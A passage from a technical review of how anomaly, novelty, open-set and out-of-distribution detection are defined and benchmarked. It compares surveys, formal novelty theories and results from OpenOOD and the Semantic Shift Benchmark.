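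The greater loss may be what earlier researchers had learned about a formula. Researchers on reject options had known since 1993 that class probabilities can't show whether an input is far from every class, and had added a density test to check this. Anyone who recognised the maximum softmax probability as Chow's score would have found both the weakness and a remedy in that literature. Similarly, open-set researchers had linked unfamiliar pictures to feature vectors of small magnitude by 2018. That finding bears directly on why the maximum logit works, but Hendrycks and colleagues explained its success by the number of classes.

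The separation between fields can't fully explain the duplication, though. Outlier exposure, energy training, the 2021 reject class and the density repairs all belong to out-of-distribution detection. Researchers who used the same name for the problem and the same benchmarks still produced methods that turned out to be closely related. Even the unifying work overlapped. Two 2022 papers, one by Zhang and Wischik and one by Bitterwolf and colleagues, reduced density scores to likelihood ratios, and the first does not cite the second. The table lists only suspected duplicates, so it can't show what share of the fields' output they make up, or whether that share is higher between fields than within one.

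## 2021 to 2026: surveys and formal theories try to order the names

When researchers keep finding the same methods under different names, one remedy is to define the tasks side by side and see which overlap. Researchers tried this in several surveys from 2020 onwards, starting from the names already in use. A team in a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, instead started from a formal model of an agent and its surroundings and tried to derive kinds of novelty from it.

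### Four questions that sort five tasks

Yang and colleagues posted their survey in 2021, and a journal version followed in 2024. They group anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition, out-of-distribution detection and outlier detection under the heading "generalized out-of-distribution detection", and tell them apart by four questions:

1. Should the system detect covariate shift or semantic shift?
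2. Do the known data form one class or several?
3. Must the system also classify the inputs it accepts?
4. Does the system learn from training data and judge new inputs later, or does it have all the data from the start?

| Task | Shift | Known classes | Classifies known inputs? | All data at once? | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory anomaly detection | Covariate | Treated as one | No | No | Find defects in photographs of a product |
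| One-class novelty detection | Semantic | One | No | No | Train on one handwritten digit, flag the other nine |
| Multi-class novelty detection | Semantic | Several | No | No | Train on six digits, flag the other four |
| Open-set recognition | Semantic | Several | Yes | No | The same, but also name the six known digits |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Semantic | Several | Yes | No | Train on CIFAR-10, flag photographs of house numbers |
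| Outlier detection | Either | The majority of the data | No | Yes | Find a few stray digits in a collection of one digit |

Semantic anomaly detection has no row of its own because Yang and colleagues consider it the same task as novelty detection.

In the table, one-class novelty detection becomes multi-class novelty detection when the known data contain several classes, and multi-class novelty detection becomes open-set recognition when the system must also assign each known input to its class. Out-of-distribution detection has the same four answers as open-set recognition, so the table does not distinguish them. Yang and colleagues do list differences between the two, in benchmarks, extra training data and the range of applications.

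This result depends on what "distribution" means. Yang and colleagues hold that for most machine-learning tasks it should mean the distribution of labels. If it means the distribution of inputs, the answer to the first question changes and the two tasks become different.

Yang and colleagues defend their reading with a second definition, under which an input is out of distribution if the model "cannot or does not want to generalize" to it. People expect an image classifier to cope with new lighting or a new style, so it should reject only new classes. A program that has learned to play one game may not be meant to act in any other environment, so any change in its input counts as out of distribution. The definition is sensible, but it depends on the designer's aims as well as on the data, so a photograph of a dog at night can be out of distribution for one product and in distribution for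 another.

Four questions with two answers each allow sixteen combinations. Most have no name, including the task of sorting inputs into several classes while rejecting those that show covariate shift. Researchers usually publish work on this task as out-of-distribution detection, which helps explain why that name covers more than one problem.

Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that outlier detection fits their scheme badly, since it has no separate training stage, and say they included it partly because the term confuses readers. The scheme has no row for selective classification or failure detection, because none of the four questions concerns whether the classifier's answer is right. The survey lists "learning with rejection" only among the neighbouring topics.

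### What counts as a novelty

The surveys disagree most about the word "novelty". Yang and colleagues use it for an input from a class absent from training. They separate novelty detection from anomaly detection mainly by the attitude taken toward the input, treating an anomaly as a possible sign of error or fraud and a novelty as something the system might learn from.

Salehi and Mirzaei distinguish these tasks by their training data. They describe open-set recognition as training on K of the N classes in a dataset and testing on all N. Novelty detection, which they equate with one-class classification, is the extreme case in which K is 1, and it assumes that every training example is normal. Anomaly detection uses unfiltered training data, such as a week of pictures from a factory camera that may include a few damaged screws, so the method has to determine which examples are normal.

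A third account comes from Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*. They start from a distribution of normal data with density p⁺(x), and define the set of anomalies as

A = {x : p⁺(x) ≤ τ}

where the threshold τ is low enough that normal data rarely fall in A. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 0.058 makes every value beyond ±1.96 an anomaly. About 5% of normal data lie out there too, so even a perfect detector of this kind raises false alarms.

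Ruff and colleagues also report that some authors divide the members of A into three kinds. An anomaly comes from a different process than the normal data, an outlier is a rare product of the normal process, and a novelty appears when the normal process changes. If cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, a LaPerm (a rare cat breed) is an outlier, and a cat of a newly created breed is a novelty.

After explaining the distinction, they drop it and call every member of A an anomaly, because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. Hojjati and colleagues nevertheless adopted the distinction and cited the review as the source of their definitions, though their example uses horses instead of cats.

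The table applies these definitions to a detector that has learned from pictures of ordinary cats.

| Definition | Dog | Rare existing breed of cat | New breed of cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | novelty | normal | normal |
| Salehi and Mirzaei | novelty | normal | normal |
| Distinction reported by Ruff and colleagues | anomaly | outlier | novelty |
| Ruff and colleagues' own usage | anomaly | anomaly | anomaly |

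The definitions in the first and third rows classify the dog and the new breed in opposite ways: one counts only the dog as a novelty, and the other counts only the new breed. Two papers using these definitions could both report a 90% detection rate for novelties even if no type of input counted as a novelty in both.

The distinction by origin also has a practical weakness, because a detector receives only the picture, not the process that produced it. Origin and density can conflict. In Zhang and Wischik's example, the tightly clustered outsiders come from a different process but fall where p⁺(x) is highest, so they are not in A.

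Density also depends on how the system represents its inputs. Ruff and colleagues point out that a dog can be closer in pixel values to a cat with the same fur colour and texture than cats of different breeds are to each other. They therefore separate sensory anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet, from semantic ones, such as a dog among cats. Comparing pixels may be enough to find the cut, but detecting the dog requires features that describe what the picture shows, and those are hard to learn without labels.

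### Formal theories of novelty

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) funded research on systems that have to cope with unannounced changes. Its teams worked on different kinds of tasks, including games and image recognition, so they needed a definition of novelty that didn't depend on image classes. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) was the most general attempt at one. Boult and two of the co-authors, Scheirer and Dhamija, had earlier worked on open-set recognition.

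They begin with cases that ordinary usage leaves undecided. Is a visible change a novelty if it makes no difference to the task? What about a change that hurts performance but that the agent can't perceive, or a random sensor error in a world that hasn't changed? To separate these cases, the framework distinguishes three levels:

- the world state w, which the agent never sees directly;
- the observation x = P(w), where P stands for the sensors and any processing outside the agent;
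- the agent's internal state s, which may or may not be one of the states that mean "this is novel".

The framework also includes a record E of every world state the agent has been through, whether or not the agent remembers it. A new state is novel if its dissimilarity to this record exceeds a threshold δ. Worlds and observations have separate dissimilarity functions and thresholds, so something can be novel at only one level. For example, an airplane passing behind the camera changes the world state without affecting the observation, while a cracked lens can make the observation of an ordinary dog novel.

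Whether a novelty matters is a separate question, which the framework answers with a quantity called regret:

regret = loss from the agent's action − loss from the best possible action

A classifier's action is to report a label. The cat-dog classifier has positive regret if it calls the airplane a dog, but zero regret if it correctly labels the dog photographed at night, even though that photograph is novel. Averly and Chao propose rejecting only the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, which amounts to a rule about regret that ignores novelty. Boult and colleagues stress that regret is known only after the fact, and that computing it exactly requires knowing the true state of the world.

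Their worked example is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. The world state includes gravity (9.8), the pole's length (1.0), the force of each push (10) and any steady sideways force (0). The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre.

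A direct comparison of two world states would work poorly here. It would count a different starting angle as a novelty, and it would give the same weight to changes that matter and changes that don't. Boult and colleagues therefore compare what happens next. They put both worlds in the same observed state, apply the same push, and take the squared difference between the resulting observations:

D(w, v) = average of ‖next observation in w − next observation in v‖²

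The average covers the states the agent meets in the new world v, and the pushes are the ones that would be best in the old world w. Two runs of the same world have a dissimilarity of zero, wherever the pole starts.

By the usual equations of motion, if a cart is at rest with its pole upright, one push of force 10 lasting 0.02 seconds changes the cart's velocity by 0.195 metres per second and the pole's angular velocity by 0.293 radians per second. A force of 12 changes them by 0.234 and 0.351. The squared differences between these changes add up to about 0.005, and the new world is novel if the average of this sum over all states exceeds δ.

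The choice of units still affects the answer, although Boult and colleagues wanted to reduce this dependence. Measuring angles in degrees instead of radians multiplies the angular part of the sum by about 3,300. Somebody has to decide how much one degree of tilt matters compared with one centimetre of movement, and Bishop's density threshold had the same problem.

The experiments tested an agent with fixed assumptions about its world in worlds where those assumptions were wrong. As expected, dissimilarity rose with the size of the error in the pushing force or the sideways force. But performance often stayed the same. An agent that assumed the wrong gravity or pole length balanced the pole as well as before. It failed only when the pushes were too weak to counter gravity or so strong that one push tipped the pole too far. An alarm that went off for every novel world would therefore often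 interrupt an agent that was performing well.

Boult and colleagues describe Langley's 2020 theory as constructive, meaning that it specifies how to generate novelties, for example by listing the transformations that turn a known world into a new one. They object that such a theory must be incomplete, because the defined worlds and everything reachable through the listed transformations form another closed world. Their own "implicit" theory provides a test for novelty but no method for generating it, much as an equation can define a circle without instructions for drawing one.

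The objection is fair, but a weaker form of it also applies to the implicit theory, because someone must choose the variables that make up the world state. Boult and colleagues mention an invisible pendulum that hangs above the cart and sometimes hits the pole. None of their CartPole variables describes this pendulum, so worlds with and without it can have identical world states. The theory can account for the pendulum only after someone thinks of it and adds a variable.

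The framework also doesn't settle which definition of novelty to use. Each choice of spaces, functions and thresholds gives a different theory, and Boult and colleagues say that every task has infinitely many such theories. Researchers who disagree about whether the night photograph is novel can all state their views in this notation. They would at least have to write down their dissimilarity functions, which most detection papers leave unstated.

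### Four replacements for "a different distribution"

Many papers define out-of-distribution data simply as data from a distribution that differs from the training distribution. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise this definition and warn that its ambiguity could lead people to believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases.

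Defining out-of-distribution inputs as those from "a different distribution" is too broad to determine what a detector should reject. If the training set has 50% cats and the pictures that users send have 51%, the two distributions differ, so every user's picture counts as out-of-distribution, even though each could just as well have been in the training set. Random noise also comes from a different distribution, so the definition puts it in the same category as those pictures.

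Farquhar and Gal replace it with four types of distribution, called transformed, related, complement and synthetic. For the cat-dog classifier, examples would be darkened copies of the training photographs (transformed), photographs of cats and dogs from another country (related), pictures of anything other than a cat or dog (complement), and images made artificially for a test (synthetic). Farquhar and Gal also sort existing datasets and methods into these types and provide a template for authors to state which shifts their work covers.

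The types only partly match the division into covariate and semantic shift. In the examples above, the complement type is semantic and the transformed and related types are mostly covariate, but an artificial image could show either a familiar dog or an unknown object.

Later evidence supports the warning. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) introduced BROAD, a benchmark covering several kinds of shift, and found that detectors good at spotting unknown classes performed inconsistently on the others. A high AUROC against new classes is therefore weak evidence that a detector will detect a failing camera. If a paper says only that its method "detects out-of-distribution inputs", readers can't tell which kinds of shift it detects.

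### Two incompatible definitions of semantic shift

The taxonomies all rely on the distinction between covariate and semantic shift, so they are only as clear as those two terms. Yang and colleagues write that a shift in P(Y), the distribution of labels, "naturally triggers" a shift in P(X), the distribution of inputs. For new classes this is easy to check. The distribution of pictures is a mixture of the distributions for each class:

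P(x) = P(x | cat) P(cat) + P(x | dog) P(dog) + P(x | airplane) P(airplane)

If the share of airplanes rises from 0 to 10%, a tenth of the pictures come from a region of the input space that was empty before.

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, a 2024 paper by Wang, Vaze and Han that mainly compares the two fields' methods by experiment, first defines the terms differently. Here C is the class:

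- covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(C | X) stays the same;
- semantic shift: P(C | X) changes and P(X) stays the same.

Under this definition, a change of labels for the same inputs is a pure semantic shift. Valdenegro-Toro gives a medical example in which a cough that would normally suggest a cold could suggest COVID-19 during the pandemic. The arrival of airplanes is not a pure semantic shift, because it changes P(X).

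A detector that uses only the input cannot detect such a change. If P(X) stays the same, its scores have the same distribution before and after the shift, so its AUROC is 50%. Taken literally, the definition makes semantic shift impossible to detect, yet the paper reports AUROC values above 90% for it. The experiments evidently use the other meaning, in which new classes come with new images.

The relabelling example also limits what Yang and colleagues can claim. If a tenth of all patients with the same symptoms now have a new disease, P(Y) changes but P(X) doesn't. The claim assumes that each class keeps its appearance and only the mix of classes changes, which is reasonable for airplanes.

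Part of the confusion has a mathematical source. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) also sorts unfamiliar inputs by whether P(y | x) stays the same. By definition,

P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x)

This probability is well determined for a slightly darkened dog because the training data contain similar pictures. They contain no pictures like an airplane, so the formula gives 0/0 for one. The data are therefore compatible with saying either that an airplane was always an airplane, so the labelling rule is intact and only P(X) has changed, or that a new label has appeared, so the rule has changed too. This is why Valdenegro-Toro can classify new classes as feature shift while most others call them semantic shift.

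Later in the same paper, Wang, Vaze and Han propose a better definition. They describe each picture by its attributes and divide these into two groups. The semantic attributes Y_S determine the category, as the shape of a beak may determine the species of a bird. The covariate attributes Y_C, such as lighting, can vary freely without changing the category. Then

- semantic shift means that the distribution of Y_S differs between training and testing;
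- covariate shift means that the distribution of Y_C differs.

Their example is a driving system that has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a semantic shift and a car at night is a covariate shift. Because pictures depend on both groups of attributes, a new class may now change P(X), which agrees with Yang's account. A bicycle at night is both kinds of shift, which the first definition did not allow.

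Two difficulties remain. Whether an attribute is semantic depends on the list of classes. Breed is a covariate attribute for a classifier that tells cats from dogs, but a semantic one for a classifier that identifies breeds. The definition also applies to each group of attributes separately, so it doesn't cover changes in how they combine. Suppose the training pictures show equal numbers of dogs and cats, with all the dogs by day and all the cats by night, and this is reversed in use. Half the pictures still show dogs and half are still dark, so neither distribution has changed, but a classifier that had learned to rely on lighting would be wrong every time. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* acknowledges that no single way of framing distribution shift is best.

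### Usage in 2026

The 2021 surveys did not give the field a common vocabulary. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare their survey with those of Yang and Salehi, but distinguish several of the terms differently. They say that anomaly detection trains only on normal samples, whereas Salehi and Mirzaei allow for contaminated data. They also say that it looks for perceptual anomalies, not semantic ones. They describe novelty detection as finding surprises in familiar contexts, such as a new topic on social media.

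Lu and colleagues also separate the two fields that Yang's four questions merge. They say open-set recognition looks for new classes within the same domain, while out-of-distribution detection identifies any out-of-distribution data. But they define out-of-distribution data in their first paragraph as samples that belong to no training category. A new breed in a test of dog breeds fits both descriptions, so the boundary is hard to apply even within their survey.

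Valdenegro-Toro's textbook (November 2026) uses the broad definition mentioned earlier, under which a detector should reject any input whose label or features are dissimilar to the training set. It cites the 2024 version of Yang's survey for this, but the survey mostly restricts the task to new labels. Students who learn from the book will therefore use a broader definition than its source does. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, also from 2026, keeps to the narrower definition. The textbook also calls non-overlapping labels "label shift", a term it defines a page earlier as a change in labels while the features stay the same.

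Researchers have also combined the old names into new ones. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find defects in industrial parts, such as screws and washers, from three-dimensional scans. The detector trains on many normal parts and a few with known kinds of defect, such as scratches. In testing, it has to flag parts with kinds of defect it has never seen, such as dents. The paper traces this "open-set supervised" setting to Ding, Pang and Shen (2022).

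Most work on open-set recognition involves telling several normal classes apart, but here the normal parts form a single class, and "open-set" refers to the list of defects. Yang's four questions can't distinguish this task from ordinary sensory anomaly detection, because none of them concerns whether the training data include labelled examples of what to reject. The 2013 definition of open-set recognition fits better because it allows known classes that serve only as negative examples, as the scratched parts do here. Salehi and Mirzaei had also observed that training on a few labelled anomalies is much the same idea as outlier exposure, although each field treated it as new.

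Another hybrid combines labelled training examples with access to all the data at once. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (Hossain, Fuad and colleagues, 2026) examines open-set anomaly detection in graphs, which are networks of linked items such as customers and their transactions. The detector learns from some normal items and from anomalies of a single class, and must also find anomalies of other classes. The whole network, including the unlabelled test items, is visible during training. In Yang's scheme, only outlier detection has access to all the data, and it has no labelled training examples.

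Even "anomaly" has two meanings in these tests. In three of the eight networks that Hossain and colleagues used, the anomalies are real fraud cases. In the other five, they are small classes relabeled as anomalies. In three of those five, any class with at most 5% of the items counts as anomalous.

The difference affects which methods appear to work. Their own detector uses pseudo-labelling, which means it labels some of the unlabelled items itself and then trains on them. This step raised AUROC by 3.8 to 6.5 percentage points on three of the networks with relabelled classes, but didn't raise it on any of the networks with real fraud. The fraud networks contain only one class of anomaly, so they can't be used to test whether a detector finds unseen kinds. All the evidence on that point comes from relabelled classes.

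## 2018 to 2026: the fields' methods are tested against each other

Comparing definitions can show that two fields study the same task, but to find out whose methods do it better, researchers have to run them on the same networks, with the same training data and outsiders. When they did, the choice of test often affected the results more than the field a method came from.

### A third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little published an early comparison, *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, in 2019 (first version 2018). They wrote that without a standard problem definition or a thorough evaluation, nobody could tell whether the new detectors were reliable. They compared methods from research on uncertainty, abstention, anomalies and novelty, and from recent papers on deep networks. The methods included OpenMax, ODIN and a threshold on the maximum softmax probability.

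Many detectors have settings that somebody must choose with the help of example outsiders. Shafaei and colleagues thought it too optimistic to use the same kinds of outsiders for tuning and testing, as Liang and colleagues had done with ODIN. They proposed a test with three datasets, called OD-test:

1. Train the method on a source dataset, such as CIFAR-10.
2. Choose the threshold and any other settings with the help of a second dataset, such as handwritten digits.
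3. Measure accuracy on an equal mix of source pictures and pictures from a third dataset, which the method has never met.

They repeated this for every compatible combination of datasets, 308 for each method. An ordinary two-way classifier trained to tell the source from the second dataset showed the danger most clearly. It was almost perfect on new pictures from those two datasets, but its accuracy averaged only 68% when the outsiders came from a third dataset. Guessing would give 50%. ODIN did best on large, varied pictures, but its average stayed below 80%. On average, even measuring the pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest training picture beat a threshold on the maximum softmax probability.

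These accuracies look much worse than the AUROC values of the time, partly because accuracy depends on the choice of threshold and AUROC does not. Suppose all source pictures score above 0.8, the digits used for tuning score 0.1, and the third dataset scores 0.5. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.8 separates the source from the digits. If the method sets the threshold at 0.3, it accepts every picture from the third dataset and its accuracy is 50%, even though the score ranks every source picture above them and so has an AUROC of 100%. Some of the failures may therefore come from the threshold rather than the score. They would still affect users, because someone has to set the threshold before the real outsiders arrive.

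Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared the maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of familiar and foreign datasets. They found no stable ranking, even with AUROC, which needs no threshold. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how the features vary together. It beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only 3 when the training data was cut to a tenth.

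Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix, a table showing how each pair of features varies together. Their network, a ResNet-34, has 512 features in its last layer, so the table has 131,328 distinct entries. A tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 pictures, which is very few for estimating that many entries.

Tajwar and colleagues also built two small artificial datasets to show that even careful experiments would not find a method that is always best. In one, the outsiders lie far from the training data and far from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is more confident about them than about familiar inputs, so the maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training example has an AUROC of 100%. In the other, the outsiders lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray training examples, and the maximum softmax probability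 has an AUROC of 100%, while the distance has only 32.5%. They concluded that the problem was too broad, and urged researchers to look for narrower problems on which methods would perform consistently.

### Better classifiers and harder unknowns

Open-set researchers generally reported that their methods were far better than a threshold on the maximum softmax probability. Vaze and colleagues pointed out that the new methods often used carefully tuned training and that papers often omitted how accurately the networks classified known classes. Part of the reported progress could have come from better classifiers.

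Vaze and colleagues therefore also trained the baseline with more passes through the data and more randomly altered copies of the pictures. On the usual split of CIFAR-10, with six known classes and four unknown, its AUROC rose from 67.7% to 90.1%. Switching to the maximum logit raised it to 93.6%. Over six standard tests the average gain was 15.6 percentage points, of which 13.9 came from the training alone. They then gave the same improvements to ARPL+CS, a leading open-set method. ARPL learns a point for each class that represents everything outside that class, and CS adds generated pictures as stand-ins for unknown classes. With the improvements, the average for ARPL+CS differed from the baseline's by 0.03 points.

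Classification accuracy and open-set AUROC had a correlation of 0.95 across three methods and the standard small tests. Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation by arguing that a more accurate network tends to be better calibrated, so its low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown class. But calibration concerns only inputs from known classes, so good calibration doesn't guarantee that the network will have low confidence on inputs from unknown ones.

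Shafaei and colleagues had found no such link. Several of their detectors worked better on a VGG network than on a ResNet, although ResNets generally classify images more accurately. The two results can be reconciled, because accuracy predicts open-set performance best when the networks are otherwise similar. On ImageNet, where Vaze and colleagues compared many types of network, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was at least 0.99.

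Later work limits the claim further. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports that Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of pictures and their labels, raised a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 95.8%. AUROC also rose slightly on open-set splits, from 90.3% to 90.7%, but the maximum logit's average AUROC against other datasets, the out-of-distribution test, fell from 94.4% to 86.6%. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) cites a study by Krumpl and colleagues with a similar result. Across 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, detection improved with accuracy up to a point, then declined slightly for recipes such as Mixup.

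Vaze and colleagues were also dissatisfied with the tests. A network trained on airplanes, cars, ships and trucks might have to reject bees and babies, and nobody could tell whether it was responding to a new kind of object or just a different sort of picture. Their Semantic Shift Benchmark controls how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. In its largest part, the known classes are the usual 1,000 from ImageNet, and the unknown ones come from a larger version of ImageNet. The classes form a tree, with "elephant" under "mammal" and "mammal" under "vertebrate". Vaze and colleagues counted the steps along the tree from each candidate unknown class to all the known classes, then chose 1,000 distant classes for an easy test and 1,000 close ones for a hard test.

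The other three parts cover bird species, car models and aircraft variants. The bird pictures are labeled with 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. An unknown species belongs in the hard group if it shares most of its attributes with a known one. With the maximum logit, AUROC was 88.3% for the easy group of birds and 79.3% for the hard group.

This design also made it possible to test openness, the measure of difficulty that Scheirer and colleagues had proposed in 2013. The kind of unknown class mattered far more than the number. Raising the number of unknown ImageNet classes from 1,000 to 10,000 increased openness from 18% to 59% but lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Replacing the easy classes with the same number of hard ones left openness unchanged but lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points.

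### OpenOOD puts the fields in one table

Until then, every team had built its own comparison. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced shared software for running and adding methods. The software follows the scheme of an earlier survey, also led by Yang, that sorts the fields by four questions. It contained 35 methods: 22 from out-of-distribution detection, 4 from anomaly detection, 3 from open-set recognition, and 6 from work on uncertainty and on altering training pictures. Of its nine benchmarks, four came from out-of-distribution detection, four from open-set recognition, and one, on finding defects in photographs of industrial products, from anomaly detection.

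The unification is incomplete, because Yang and colleagues could test anomaly methods on the other fields' tasks but could not test those fields' methods on the anomaly benchmark. An anomaly detector can work on CIFAR-10 by treating all ten classes as one normal class. But most open-set methods start from a classifier, and the anomaly benchmark's photographs of flawless products have no classes for it to learn.

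They reported that simple alterations to the training pictures gave the best results, that extra outside data did not seem necessary, and that methods using scores from a finished network generally did no worse than those requiring special training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested those findings on a larger scale, with 40 methods and much more work on ImageNet. They divided the outsiders into near and far groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group includes CIFAR-100, whose pictures come from the same original collection, so a detector gets little help from differences in style. This keeps the main advantage of an open-set split without shrinking the set of known classes. The far group includes digits and textures.

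The table gives the AUROC of seven methods in that comparison.

| Method | Field | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | Open-set | 87.6% | 89.6% | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| ARPL | Open-set | 87.4% | 89.3% | 76.3% | 85.5% |
| Maximum softmax probability | Out-of-distribution | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | Both | 87.5% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
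| Nearest neighbours in feature space | Out-of-distribution | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | Out-of-distribution | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Outlier exposure | Out-of-distribution | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

The two open-set methods have no advantage on the near groups, which most resemble the tests they were designed for. ASH, which discards most of the network's activations in a late layer before it computes a score, is the best of these methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so its rank on one dataset does not predict its rank on the other. Zhang and colleagues also qualified the earlier finding about special training, because it helped on the CIFAR datasets but generally not on ImageNet.

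More recent experiments confirm that rankings shift and begin to show how. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores and grouped those whose results did not differ significantly. On convolutional networks (the traditional design for images), the energy score and the maximum logit often did best when outsiders resembled the training data. Scores based on where an input's features lie relative to the classes ranked higher as the outsiders became less similar. On vision transformers, a newer design, the best scores were often those that measure how poorly an input's features can be reconstructed from a few main directions in the training data.

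They then tried to predict which scores would suit a given network from measurements of its training features alone, such as how tightly each class clusters. Their program was trained on one type of convolutional network and shortlisted an average of about 8 of the 22 scores for another. They measured the gap in detection error between the best score on the list and the best score overall. For distant outsiders the gap was 0.50, against 2.57 for the strongest single score used everywhere. But a random list of the same length had a gap of only 1.43, so about half of the improvement came from having about eight scores to choose from. A user would still have to pick one of them. On ImageNet networks the program did about as well as a random list.

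### One set of drawings, two correct answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors on familiar objects that look unfamiliar. They expanded the set of ImageNet pictures that a detector should accept to include digitally corrupted photographs, newly collected photographs, and artistic renditions such as drawings. They call this full-spectrum detection. For near outsiders, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also lost more than 10 points, because the detectors were rejecting many pictures just for looking different.

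*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* uses the same corrupted photographs and artistic renditions, but gives a detector credit for flagging them. By that measure, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 86.7% on the renditions. A detector that flags every drawing of a dog would do well on this benchmark and badly on the other. Improving the detector can't resolve this, because the benchmarks count different answers as correct, just as the fields do for the drawing in the five-picture example.

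The formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5* does not settle the matter either. It calls a distribution out-of-distribution if practically all of its inputs fall in a region where the reference distribution has practically none. If the training set contains only photographs, drawings of dogs meet this definition. Yet the paper counts such drawings as in-distribution because their labels belong to the known classes.

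They also borrowed the goal of open-set recognition, minimising open space risk, and turned it into a ratio:

risk = accepted outsiders / (accepted outsiders + accepted familiar inputs)

If a detector accepts 90 familiar pictures and 10 outsiders, the risk is 10%. This formula measures risk by where outsiders occur, whereas the 2013 formula used the volume of empty space. Both are poor targets by themselves, because a detector can keep the risk low by accepting almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the underlying task matters too, and used AUROC in practice.

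A shared benchmark also helps only if researchers use it. Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern. They wrote that the confusion had continued after the first OpenOOD came out.

### Outlier exposure on larger tests

Wang, Vaze and Han made the most direct comparison between open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection in their 2024 paper, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They combined three kinds of training with a range of scores and tested the combinations on both fields' benchmarks. For out-of-distribution detection, they trained on all of CIFAR-10 and used six other datasets, including textures, house numbers and scenes, as the out-of-distribution data. For open-set recognition, they used four tests with held-out classes, built from the CIFAR datasets and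 TinyImageNet. Each figure in the table is an average AUROC over five runs.

| Training | Score | Out-of-distribution tests | Open-set tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum softmax probability | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Standard | Maximum logit | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| ARPL+CS | Maximum logit | 95.0% | 92.3% |
| Outlier exposure | Maximum softmax probability | 98.6% | 93.2% |
| Outlier exposure | Maximum logit | 98.6% | 93.6% |

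Methods that did well on one field's tests tended to do well on the other's, so the other field's methods would have been worth trying for researchers in either one. ARPL+CS, an open-set method, and outlier exposure, which comes from the other field, each improved on standard training on both fields' tests.

Outlier exposure with the maximum softmax probability gained 4.5 to 8.5 points over standard training on the three open-set tests built from CIFAR. On TinyImageNet, the hardest of the four, it lost about a point, which the averages obscure.

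Wang, Vaze and Han then moved to larger pictures and the Semantic Shift Benchmark. They tried outlier exposure with outside pictures from either Places, which contains scenes, or YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million pictures from Flickr. All results in the next table use the maximum logit, and each cell gives the AUROC on the easy unknowns, then on the hard ones.

| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft | Reported average |
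|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.3 / 75.1 | 88.3 / 79.3 | 94.0 / 82.2 | 90.7 / 82.6 | 84.1 |
| Outlier exposure, Places | 82.4 / 75.6 | 79.2 / 73.8 | 91.0 / 78.7 | 88.4 / 79.2 | 80.8 |
| Outlier exposure, YFCC15M | 79.4 / 72.6 | 75.2 / 70.3 | 84.0 / 71.3 | 74.2 / 66.6 | 71.1 |

Outlier exposure, which had dominated the small tests, now did worse on average than ordinary training. With Places as the outside data, it slightly beat ordinary training on ImageNet but did 9 points worse on the easy birds. The published averages contain an error somewhere, since the individual results average 74.2% for YFCC15M, not 71.1%, and 81.0% for Places, but outlier exposure does worse than ordinary training on either set of figures.

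Wang, Vaze and Han attribute the reversal to overlap between the outside training images and the unfamiliar images in the test. For the small tests, the outside training data were 300,000 random images. A collection that large and varied contains many images that resemble the textures and scenes in the test, so the network has already been trained to give such images low confidence. An unknown bird species differs from the known ones in details such as bill shape, and training on photographs of kitchens and beaches does not make a network sensitive to those details.

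To check this, they searched both the familiar and the outside training data for the pictures most similar to each test outsider in the network's feature space. On the small tests the closest matches came from the outside data, but on the large tests this was not consistently true. Detection also became worse as the average distance from the test outsiders to their nearest neighbours in the outside data grew.

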